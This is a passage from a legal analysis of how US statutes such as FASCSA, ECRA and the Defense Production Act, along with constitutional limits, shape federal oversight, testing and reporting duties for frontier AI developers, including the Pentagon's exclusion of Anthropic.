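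The exclusion therefore continues, despite a permanent injunction in California against the other designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government "only had to win once", which is true of keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. It is less true of the wider campaign against Anthropic, since FASCSA does not support a ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. The contract clause that applies FASCSA orders forbids contractors to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract", and nobody yet knows whether this covers, for example, payroll software that runs on Claude. National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely because of this uncertainty, so the narrower order may still produce some of the effect that Lin prohibited.

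### From exclusion to testing

FASCSA has a more direct use in AI oversight than the Anthropic case suggests. One action it allows is excluding a supplier that fails a "qualification requirement" meant to reduce supply chain risk. A neighbouring statute, 41 U.S.C. 3311, defines such a requirement as testing, or another demonstration of quality, that a bidder must complete before it wins a contract. An agency would therefore have a clear statutory basis to specify a security test for AI models, justify it in writing, and turn away any developer whose model fails.

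The majority's reading of "manipulate" would let an agency use such a test to check for refusals that might interrupt its work, not only for hidden instructions and data leaks. The agency could not use FASCSA to test whether the model helps a stranger grow a pathogen, because that danger arises when the model works as its user wishes. It also could not stop a developer whose model failed the test from selling that model to everyone else.

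Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which on the majority's reading manipulates the product so as to deny a function. Yet officials have at times demanded that developers improve this training, as Commerce did with Fable 5 in June. An agency is unlikely to object to safeguards it requested, but a developer could satisfy one department's safety testers with restrictions that another department treats as grounds for exclusion.

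Exclusion also weakens the government's other tools. A delivery clause can require tests only from a company that has a contract, so when the Pentagon removed Anthropic from its supply chain, it gave up the chance to demand test results as a condition of supplying Claude. An official who wants information from a developer therefore has a reason to use exclusion sparingly.

One statute can stand in for another to the extent that both support the same demand on the same companies. FASCSA could replace section 3252 because both let the Pentagon refuse a supplier. The trade laws could replace the emergency law because they also allow tariffs. The health-funding law could not replace OSHA's powers because it did not cover warehouses or offices. Most of the duties in a composite scheme for AI resemble the vaccine mandates in this respect. For example, if a court struck down a hold on domestic releases,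 compute reporting under section 705 would survive but would not delay any release.

Compute reporting has better substitutes. If officials could no longer use section 705, they could still get some of the same figures from cloud companies about their foreign customers, from suppliers through contract terms, and from the FTC's special reports. Each source covers different companies and has its own restrictions on sharing, so coverage would be patchy, as it was for the tariffs after February. The figures would still be useful, especially if officials had prepared these alternatives before losing section 705. Trump could announce a surcharge within hours of the tariff ruling because section 122 required no investigation. Few of the AI powers can be used that quickly, and a new annual survey can take many months to approve.

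A ruling against one substitute can weaken the others, as Judge Brown's use of the OSHA ruling shows. If a court held that one of the information powers (section 705, section 6(b) or the Atomic Energy Act's investigation power) does not let officials order new tests, lawyers would soon cite that ruling against the other two. A contract that specifies the tests, or an export licence that depends on them, would be much less vulnerable, because neither relies on stretching the meaning of "report".

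Government lawyers would also have to be consistent across cases. Commerce would defend a section 705 survey by saying that it needs red-team results to judge the reliability of the defence industry's suppliers, and an export condition by saying that it needs the same results to judge what a foreign user could do with the model. Both can be true. But if Commerce tried to look less like a regulator in the survey case by saying that the tests reveal little about foreign misuse, the developer's lawyers would quote that statement against it in the export case.

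## Routes to court, remedies and what survives a partial loss

On 9 March 2026, Anthropic filed two lawsuits over its exclusion by the Pentagon. Within a month, a judge in San Francisco had blocked the government's wider ban, but the D.C. Circuit had refused to pause the order labeling the company a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The D.C. Circuit judges refused even though they expected Anthropic to "suffer some irreparable harm". A developer challenging oversight based on several statutes could need more than two lawsuits, because each statute affects who can sue, in which court, and how closely judges will examine the government's decision.

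### A separate route for each power

| Power | Who can sue | Where | What the court asks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA rule | A company that must comply | Federal district court | Does the rule fit the statute, and did the agency follow procedure and reason adequately? (the APA test) | The agency's file |
| ECRA order or letter | Anyone it injures | Federal district court | Did Commerce defy a clear statutory command or the Constitution? | Mainly the order and the statute |
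| IEEPA rule or order | Anyone it injures | Usually a federal district court | The APA test for an agency, a narrower one for the President | The agency's file, with secret parts for the judge alone |
| Contract clause | Bidders before the award, the contractor afterwards | Court of Federal Claims; a district court for the rule behind the clause | The APA test for bids and rules, contract law for disputes | The purchase file, or new evidence in a contract dispute |
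| FASCSA exclusion | The supplier that received notice, within 60 days | D.C. Circuit only | Close to the APA test | The agency's file, with secret parts for the judges alone |
| Federal Power Act order | A party to FERC's case that first asked FERC to reconsider | A federal appeals court | Did FERC err in law, and does substantial evidence support its facts? | FERC's record |

Some of these routes close quickly. A party has 30 days to ask FERC to reconsider an order, and it usually loses any argument it leaves out of that request. A bidder normally has to object to a testing clause before bids close, because once it signs the contract it has accepted the clause.

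FERC's procedure applies to only part of energy law. The U.S. Code's *Judicial review* requires a challenge to any other Energy Department programme to follow the procedure in that programme's own statute. This is why Bitcoin miners could challenge a federal energy survey directly in a district court in Waco.

### What ECRA leaves open

The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts the "functions exercised" under ECRA from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. A developer therefore cannot ask a court to set aside an export order merely because Commerce reasoned badly or misread the law. The earlier Export Administration Act of 1979 contained a similar exclusion, and an appendix published by the National Academies argued that courts could safely review more export decisions if they stayed out of political questions.

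FedEx tested which claims remain open when it sued in 2019. BIS had twice accused the company of carrying goods to recipients who needed a licence, and FedEx had paid $370,000 and then $500,000 to settle. It argued that Commerce could not punish a courier that did not know a shipment was illegal. The government replied that Congress had barred courts from hearing such claims. Bates (2020), in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, disagreed, because ECRA mentions only the APA, and judges stopped officials from exceeding their powers long before the APA existed. Sovereign immunity, which normally protects the government from suit, does not cover an official who acts beyond his statutory authority.

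FedEx still lost. The older kind of suit, called ultra vires review, succeeds only if Congress has not barred all review, no other route exists, and the agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear prohibition in the statute. FedEx asked the D.C. Circuit for a less demanding test, since Congress had removed only APA review. The court refused in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (Millett, 2022), because an easier test would have restored the APA suit that Congress had ruled out. ECRA requires wilfulness for criminal penalties but mentions no mental state for the civil offence of aiding a violation, so Commerce had not violated a clear prohibition.

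FedEx also argued in a footnote that the exclusion did not apply because an unauthorised act is not a "function" under ECRA. The court treated this as a restatement of the same claim. A developer might well make the argument again if Commerce used ECRA to hold back a purely domestic release, but it would need to develop the argument fully.

Eleven days later the same court decided a harder case. Commerce had barred exports to Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, because it believed the mill used forced labour. The company denied this and pointed out that ECRA's instruction to list dangerous foreign parties refers to a policy on weapons, terrorism and similar threats, while human rights appear in a different paragraph. Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, answered that ECRA also lets Commerce "undertake any other action as is necessary" to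 carry out the Act. He accepted that the company's interpretive arguments might settle a close case, but said they could not create a clear prohibition that the text lacked. He also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever be ultra vires.

The Supreme Court's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) restated the test just as strictly. Texas and a ranching and oil company had challenged a licence to store spent nuclear fuel, and six justices said they had presented an ordinary dispute about statutory authority as an ultra vires claim. The decision came a year after *Loper Bright*, so the end of deference to agencies in APA cases has not made ultra vires claims easier to win. Farah (2025), in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions*, reported that at least two legal experts expected the ruling to limit ultra vires challenges to executive action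 more widely.

These cases change which objection to the June 2026 letter to Anthropic is strongest. A court reading the law for itself would probably reject the idea that every use of a model by a foreigner is an export, but ECRA does not give the developer that kind of review. The detailed definition of "release" is in Commerce's own regulations, and Katsas doubted that ultra vires review extends to an agency's own regulations. The cloud advisory opinions give the developer even weaker grounds for a challenge. ECRA does define "export" itself, so the developer has some statutory text to rely on. Commerce would respond by pointing to distillation, and it would only have to show that it had not plainly defied the statutory definition.

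The procedural objection looks stronger, because section 4817's requirement of notice and comment is the sort of specific command that courts enforce through ultra vires review. But the letter's other ground, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, does not depend on notice and comment.

Constitutional claims also survive, because *Webster v. Doe* (1988) requires Congress to be very clear before courts will read a statute as barring them. A developer cannot simply relabel a statutory objection as a constitutional one, though, because *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) held that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Judge Bates rejected FedEx's constitutional claim that the penalties were irrational, finding that strict liability for couriers was a rational way to protect national security.

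A company could instead ignore the order and defend itself afterwards, since ECRA allows a civil penalty only after a formal hearing. Few boards would take that risk, because a wilful violation can be punished by up to 20 years in prison.

### The narrower exemption in the Defense Production Act

The U.S. Code's *Public participation in rulemaking* exempts DPA regulations from sections 551 to 559 of title 5, the part of the APA that governs how agencies make rules. It does not mention sections 701 to 706, which govern judicial review, whereas ECRA's exemption covers both groups of sections. A developer could therefore challenge a final DPA reporting rule under the ordinary APA test, and a judge would decide independently what section 705 of the DPA means.

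Government lawyers' one textual reply is that the review sections take their definition of "agency action" from section 551, which the DPA excludes. But borrowing a definition from section 551 does not make a regulation subject to it, and ECRA shows the wording Congress uses when it wants to exclude review. The DPA also has a section headed "Liability for compliance with invalid regulations" (U.S. Code 2023), which Congress would hardly have needed if nobody could have a DPA regulation declared invalid.

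Unlike a company challenging a rule, the recipient of an agency subpoena usually cannot sue at once, because the subpoena has no force of its own until a court orders compliance. When the agency seeks that order, the judge asks whether the inquiry is within the agency's authority, whether the demand is definite enough, and whether the information is relevant. Waiting for the agency to go to court is riskier under section 705 than under most subpoena powers, because wilful refusal is also a crime.

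An official who wants the same test results could thus face full APA review under the DPA but almost none under ECRA, which is a strong incentive to attach as many duties as possible to export licences. This helps only where there is an export to license, and Commerce would lose some of the benefit if it used both powers in one document instead of two. If it sent a developer a single letter that imposed a licence condition and also demanded answers under section 705 of the DPA, a judge would probably apply the APA to the demand for answers and could then examine the reasoning for both.

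### Letters, agreements and requests

The APA lets a company sue only over final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished deciding, and its decision must have legal consequences. The form of the decision does not matter much. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), a couple could challenge an order to restore a building plot before the EPA tried to enforce it, because the order already exposed them to rising penalties. A letter telling one developer to get a licence has comparable consequences, but ECRA exempts export letters from APA review.

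Sometimes the recipient welcomes the letter and outsiders sue. The State Department told courts for years that national security would be endangered if a company called Defense Distributed put computer files for 3D-printed guns online. In 2018 it settled with the company and sent it a letter approving publication. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later. Lasnik (2019), in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State*, held that they could sue because their interest in preventing violence within their borders was at least marginally related to the purposes of the arms export law, and he vacated the letter.

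That suggests a state or a competitor might challenge a private letter clearing a frontier model for "trusted partners". But the ruling is a weak precedent. It concerned a statute that expressly protects decisions to add items to the control list but not decisions to remove them, and the Ninth Circuit appears to have barred APA review of the permanent rules that followed.

An agreement is harder to challenge in court because the developer consented to it. FedEx gave up its right to seek judicial review in both of its settlements, and CAISI could ask for the same waiver in a testing agreement. The waiver would bind the developer but not its customers, and it would be weaker if the developer could show that officials had obtained it by an unlawful threat.

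A request that a developer may decline is not final agency action, but calling a request voluntary does not settle the question if officials treat refusal as a violation. An agency that wants to keep its testing requests out of court should therefore state in writing that developers may decline without penalty, and its export and contracting officers must not penalize those that do.

### Customers who sue when the developer will not

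A developer that depends on an agency's goodwill may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did with Commerce in June. Its customers may have less to lose by suing. To have standing, they must show an injury that the government caused and a court can remedy.

An indirect injury can be enough for standing. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), states could challenge a citizenship question on the census because some households would predictably refuse to answer, and those states would lose federal money as a result. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers could challenge California's vehicle emission rules, which applied to carmakers, because the rules were meant to reduce fuel purchases. If Commerce forbids a developer to supply a model, a software company that loses access to it has a more direct injury than the plaintiffs in either case.

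The larger obstacle is timing, because the government can lift an order before a judge rules, as it did in Legion's suit over Fable 5. Lifting the order does not always end the case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government removed a man from the No Fly List and promised not to put him back on it based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court let his suit continue because these steps did not show that the government would not repeat the conduct he complained about. A customer who continued a suit after Commerce lifted an export order could cite *Fikre*, particularly if officials still defended their legal theory.

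Some statutes keep customers out of court even if they have been injured. Under FASCSA, a party that received notice can petition the D.C. Circuit, which notes that the statute bars all other review. A company that builds products on Claude therefore has no obvious way to contest an order excluding Anthropic. In the nuclear case, the Supreme Court turned away a company that had commented on the project and tried to join the licensing proceeding, because the regulator had never admitted it as a party. FERC's cases have a similar requirement, so a cloud company that expects a grid rule to affect it needs to join the case at FERC while the rule is still a proposal.

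### National security and secret evidence

Even where the APA applies, judges defer more to the executive on national security. Judge Millett went further in the FedEx case and held that courts owe "special deference" to an agency's interpretation of a statute in this field. Court cases involving two Chinese technology companies have since shown that outcomes depend heavily on the evidence and the wording of the law.

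In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Communist Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from buying its shares. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. In *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense*, Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing that March. He noted that these technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics and that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the same award. The Pentagon had also not used its listing power for almost two decades, which made it hard to claim urgency. It dropped the listing in May.

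The drone maker DJI lost a similar case in 2025 under a newer law, which also covers companies that contribute to China's fusion of civilian and military industry. White & Case's *Court upholds Department of Defense designation of DJI* explains that the court found no proof that the Communist Party indirectly owned the company. The court still upheld the designation because DJI was officially recognised as a national technology centre and its drones had clear military uses. The Pentagon did not have to answer each of DJI's submissions individually.

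Both companies had APA review. Xiaomi won by arguing that the evidence was weak. That argument would have been nearly useless against an export order under ECRA, but it could work again against a DPA rule or a FASCSA exclusion. An agency that requires developers to report cyber tests should therefore include test results in the record, such as the UK AI Security Institute's findings on Mythos, and explain how they support that requirement.

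Some of that file may be secret. IEEPA and FASCSA both let the government show classified material to the judges without showing it to the challenger. The Constitution sets a minimum for what the challenger must be shown. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, although the statute barred review of the President's decision itself. If a duty applied only to models that exceeded the NSA's classified benchmark, a developer could probably demand its model's result and an unclassified summary of the reasons, but not the test questions.

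### The reasons the agency gave

A court normally judges an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation, saying that judge-made rules required this. The Supreme Court found that those rules did not, and refused to uphold the decision on policy grounds that the Commission had not adopted. The Commission then reached the same result for its own stated reasons, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

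Millett read an earlier D.C. Circuit decision as applying the *Chenery* rule to ultra vires suits too, so the rule seems to apply despite ECRA's exclusion of the APA. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on emerging technology and diversion. In court, Commerce would have had trouble switching to the separate ban on serving foreign military intelligence users, even though that ban might have supported a narrower order. It could have issued a new letter citing the ban, which *Chenery* allows.

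For a composite scheme, the agency therefore has to explain how each statute supports each duty. Listing many statutes at the top of an order adds little. If the agency cites the DPA for compute reporting and mentions export law only in passing, it cannot expect a court to uphold the duty under export law later.

An agency can protect a decision by giving two reasons that would each justify it. Federal courts in Washington, D.C. usually uphold a decision if one independent ground is sound and the agency would have acted on that ground alone. A court upheld DJI's listing on this basis. But the remaining ground must support the whole order. If a court rejected the emerging technology ground in Lutnick's letter, the diversion ground might justify cutting off suspicious accounts but not every foreign user. A better order would state that each ground is sufficient and specify which restrictions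 would remain if only that ground held.

### Pretext

Officials who fit one policy into several statutes will be tempted to misstate the purpose of each duty, and a court may reject their explanation. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help the Justice Department enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court held that the law allowed such a question and that the evidence could support asking it, but by five votes to four it rejected the explanation as "contrived" and sent the matter back to the department. The census forms had to go to print, so the administration dropped the question.

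The same could happen if a President announced a plan to license frontier models and Commerce then issued a section 705 survey that mentioned only defence supply chains. Emails showing that officials chose the policy before looking for a statute would hurt the government's case, but a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith before a judge will order the government to produce evidence beyond the administrative record.

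Mixed motives do not by themselves make an agency's action unlawful. In the census case, the Court accepted that officials often have unstated reasons and prefer some policies before they see the evidence. A scheme built on several statutes is safer if the government admits that the duties serve one policy and then shows that each also serves a real purpose under its own statute. For example, a compute survey that the Pentagon uses to plan its purchases of computing power is easy to defend, regardless of who proposed it.

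Pretext is a weaker objection to an export order, because the census ruling applied the APA, which doesn't govern review of such orders. The developer would have to show an unconstitutional motive, such as retaliation for speech.

### When one part falls

If a court strikes down part of a rule, it asks whether the agency would have adopted the rest on its own and whether the rest can still work sensibly. Agencies often add a clause saying that each part is severable, which helps but was not enough in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The EPA had designed a pollution plan for 23 states, and other courts then put the underlying decisions on hold for 12 of them. The Supreme Court paused the plan, by five votes to four, because the agency had not explained why the same requirements still made sense for the remaining states.

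Duties under different statutes are better protected, since they are usually in separate rules and a ruling against one does not formally affect the others. Cross-references can remove that protection. Suppose that a DPA reporting rule and a contract clause each have a 70 per cent chance of surviving, independently of each other. If the clause requires a supplier to run "the tests listed in the reporting rule", it works only if both survive, which has a 49 per cent chance. Copying the list into the clause raises the clause's chance of working back to 70 per cent.

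The same goes for definitions, deadlines and cost estimates. Each rule should define the models it covers, and agencies should justify its costs without counting benefits that depend on another rule. If officials say that compute reports are worthwhile only because they trigger a release hold, the reports will be hard to defend once the hold is gone. Keeping the rules independent creates some duplication, and two agencies may update their lists at different times and ask developers for different tests.

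### Who benefits from a win

The remedy also depends on the statute. When an agency loses under the APA, the court usually vacates the rule, which cancels it for everyone. The court can instead return the rule to the agency for repair and leave it in force in the meantime. Federal courts in Washington, D.C. choose between the two by weighing the seriousness of the defect against the disruption that cancelling the rule would cause. Under that test, a poorly explained DPA reporting rule might stay in force, but a rule that section 705 of the DPA does not authorise probably would not.

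An injunction protects fewer people than cancelling a rule does. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute over the President's order on birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. The Court left open whether the APA allows a court to cancel a rule for everyone, and it did not rule out class actions.

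Because ECRA excludes the APA, a customer that defeated an export order through ultra vires review could ask for an injunction but not for vacatur under the APA. Complete relief for one software company might mean only that the developer could serve that company's foreign staff, leaving every other customer cut off. If the developer sued, complete relief would cover its whole business. Relief against contract rules can be limited in the same way. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit upheld an injunction against the contractor vaccine mandate but confined it to the states and trade association members that had sued, so it did not protect other contractors.

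A developer that wins in court is rarely compensated. The government is generally immune from damages for an unlawful regulation, so the developer could not expect to recover sales it lost while the regulation was in force. The DPA does protect a company that complied with a DPA regulation before a court struck it down. If a developer delayed a customer's order to comply, the customer could not claim damages for the delay.

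Once officials have read a trade secret in a required report, a court cannot undo the disclosure. It can make them lock away or destroy the files, as happened with the Bitcoin miners' survey answers. A developer that objects to a question therefore has good reason to seek an injunction before the first report is due. An agency that wants to keep what it collects should store each statute's data separately, so that losing its authority under one statute does not force it to destroy the data collected under the others.

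## Constitutional limits on compelled reporting and testing

A developer can raise constitutional objections whichever statute the government uses. These objections matter most under export law, because Congress has excluded most other grounds for challenging an export order. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel or restrict a company's speech, the Fourth limits searches, and the Fifth protects property and requires fair procedure. The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination covers only individuals, so a company cannot use it to refuse to report.

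### Compute figures

When the government forces a company to disclose something, a court first decides how strictly to review the demand. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests:

- Strict scrutiny is the default. The duty must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The duty must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
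- The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" to mention that losing clients might owe costs. It covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information.

California required clinics opposed to abortion to provide notices about state-funded services, including abortion. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to those notices. Since then, companies have argued that even a factual disclosure does not qualify for *Zauderer*'s lenient test if its subject is controversial.

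The closest parallel to compute reporting is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 9 November 2026. California had required large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let the state demand figures for a company's own emissions and for the energy it buys. It treated these disclosures as commercial speech and found that the requirement passed intermediate scrutiny. But it held that the state probably could not demand figures for emissions by suppliers and customers, or a report on the company's climate-related financial risks.

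A compute figure resembles a company's own emissions figure, since both describe past operations and come from the company's records. An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), supports the same view. It concerned an Oregon law that makes drug companies report prices and explain large increases. Judge Koh's majority opinion upheld the whole duty. Judge Bea, dissenting in part, thought Oregon could not demand a company's reasons for raising a price, but he accepted that it could ask about the price itself, sales revenue and how long the drug had been on sale.

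xAI is testing these rules in a challenge to a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March. The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he chose intermediate scrutiny over *Zauderer*, and that he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for the company on appeal could also endanger the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. At the hearing on 18 November, the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited the drug-price and climate rulings, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*.

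A developer can still raise credible objections to compute reporting, including one from *Sanchez*. Judge Bennett dissented in part because he thought company-level figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. His reasoning casts more doubt on requiring a developer to report on its clusters than on requiring it to report how it trained a model it sells.

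The other objection is that the Ninth Circuit treats these disclosures as commercial speech because they inform buyers or investors, whereas a report under section 705 of the Defense Production Act would normally stay in a government file and inform neither. Confidentiality does not remove the First Amendment problem either. In 2024 the same court blocked a California requirement to assess online risks to children, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential.

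The government can answer that reporting facts to a regulator differs from voicing a message. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit used that reasoning when it considered whether a lawyer had to name clients on a tax form reporting large cash payments. The D.C. Circuit, where a developer might well challenge a federal rule, has also applied *Zauderer* to meat-origin labels, even though nobody had been deceived. If a court applied strict scrutiny, requiring a developer to report a number confidentially for a security purpose would be about the narrowest demand officials could make.

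The Supreme Court may soon revise these tests. The drug companies have asked it to hear the Oregon case, and on 22 June it invited the federal government's views (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). In its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026), PhRMA complains that governments are already citing the Ninth Circuit's ruling to demand proprietary information from "emerging industries". Federal agencies run many reporting programmes, so the government has reason to resist a rule that would threaten those programmes.

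The Fourth Amendment adds little protection for compute records. If the agency has authority to ask, a demand for a quarterly count of operations is easily definite and relevant enough to satisfy *Morton Salt*.

### Test scores and risk assessments

The First Amendment protects companies much more strongly against having to give a judgment, such as that a model poses an acceptable risk to the power grid, than against having to report a fact, such as that the model completed an attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

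The leading case is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit suggested that the state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. But it applied strict scrutiny to the reporting requirement because it made companies take positions on what the judges called "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

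The climate-risk reports in *Sanchez* failed for a similar reason. They required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to judge how climate change should affect their plans. A frontier risk assessment also predicts how strangers will use a product, on a subject that now divides politicians and scientists. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that scientific disagreement alone can be enough to invalidate a reporting or warning requirement, since courts have struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate on that ground.

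Regulators would reply that a developer's estimate of how its model might be misused is no more a political statement than an engineer's estimate of how a bridge might fail. Protecting the country from a serious cyberattack is also a compelling interest. But strict scrutiny requires the government to use less restrictive means if they would work, and in *Sanchez* the court named voluntary disclosure and the state's own estimates as alternatives. CAISI's agreements with developers already provide both for AI.

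A test-reporting rule is safest under the First Amendment if it specifies the tests, requires developers to report their scores and leaves them free to add comments. An order to run the tests mainly regulates conduct, so any First Amendment objection would be to the required report.

### Government access to a model

If officials test the model themselves, the developer does not have to express an opinion, but it must give them access to it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotels had to show police their guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 5–4 because owners could not take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before complying. A subpoena that an administrative judge could review before the owner had to comply would have been enough.

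Section 705 has the same weakness if officials treat a refusal as a crime before anyone has reviewed the demand. They can avoid this by giving the developer time to object and postponing any penalty until a neutral official rules. An administrative warrant is the ordinary safeguard for entry to premises or computer systems. *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) required one for workplace safety inspections, but let inspectors obtain it under a neutral plan without suspecting a violation.

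The government might argue that frontier AI is a "closely regulated" industry, which officials can inspect without a warrant. In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Hotels did not qualify despite centuries of regulation, and no federal statute yet requires AI developers to submit to testing, so developers have a strong case that they don't qualify either. In a real emergency, however, such as a model attacking a hospital's network, officials would not have to wait for a warrant.

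Officials who send prompts through an account that the developer supplies see only the model's answers. If they copy the weights onto a government server, they hold the company's most valuable asset and can study it indefinitely. A court should therefore want a much stronger reason for copying the weights, such as tests that staff can run only in a classified facility.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides, some of it while a statute promised confidentiality. The Court held that if the agency broke that promise by disclosing or using the data, this could be a taking. Data submitted under later rules, which told companies how the agency might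 use it, had no such protection.

Requiring a report is unlikely to be a taking if the government keeps the report secret, but publishing a training method or giving it to a rival contractor might be one. Developers who report under section 705 also know that the President can override its confidentiality protection.

In the Oregon case, the drug companies argued that publishing a trade secret would always be a taking. The Ninth Circuit instead weighed three factors, which Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* lists as the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic effect and the character of the government's action. The companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports by December 2023, but Oregon had never published one.

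Another question in the petition in that case is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can reasonably expect to keep trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*. A frontier developer has a better claim to that expectation than a drug maker, because federal law has left it largely unregulated, but it still needs to show a specific loss. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI made a takings claim in its California case, and AI Law Wiki's *xAI v. Bonta* interprets the ruling against the company as requiring concrete evidence.

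Taking a copy of a model's weights would raise a harder question. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) held that the government owed compensation when it made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. The government had relied on *Monsanto*, where the company gave up its data in return for permission to sell pesticides. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished that case because raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous, and selling them is not a special government benefit. Officials would compare a frontier model to a pesticide, which is reasonable if the model can break into networks, but Congress has never made permission to sell a model a government benefit.

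Temporary testing is easier to defend against a takings claim under the Fifth Amendment, because in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) the Court distinguished ordinary health and safety inspections from takings. Even when a takings claim succeeds, the government usually has to pay compensation but can continue the programme.

### A hold on release

If what a company wants to release is speech, a release hold looks like a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The argument that software is speech began in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to put encryption software on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to publish their code without one.

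A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999. It found that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no effective judicial review. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not precedent, and the government then relaxed its rules. The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) remains precedent. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that a court may also consider what the code does. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

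Model weights fit this argument less well than source code does, because people cannot read them. A developer that publishes its weights so that others can study and change the model has a stronger First Amendment claim than one that sells access to it. Current export rules largely exempt published software, and Harvard Law Review describes that exemption as protecting First Amendment values. A hold would take effect before the developer could publish.

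The developer might argue instead that the model's answers are speech. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the public's right to receive information and on developers' editorial choices in training. The free-speech advocacy group FIRE makes a similar argument about system prompts and filters in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*.

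Courts have not yet accepted the view that a model's output is speech. In 2025 the first court to face the question, in a suit over a teenager's suicide, was "not prepared" to hold that it is (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). The case later settled, according to the same paper. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that OpenAI's free-speech defence in a suit over a mass shooting was still in dispute in October.

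In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila held that personalised social media feeds were not the platforms' own speech. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* quotes him comparing a feed to "a mirror" of the user's interests and contrasting it with the moral judgments in a platform's guidelines. That contrast could help an AI developer, because companies deliberately train models to refuse some requests and answer others in a particular way.

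The government's best reply is that a hold based on a model's hacking ability concerns what the product does, not the opinions it expresses. A court that agreed might apply intermediate scrutiny. The reply is weaker if officials withhold the whole model, including millions of harmless answers, when the developer could disable the dangerous function, and it fails if they object to the model's politics.

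If a court treated the release of a model as speech, the procedure for blocking it would also have to satisfy *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. *Freedman* requires a licensing body to decide quickly, go to court itself to keep a film off the screen, and prove its case there. An open-ended hold under export law, with almost no judicial review, would fail that test. A 30-day limit and automatic court review would help, but officials would still need legal authority to impose the hold.

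### An order against one company

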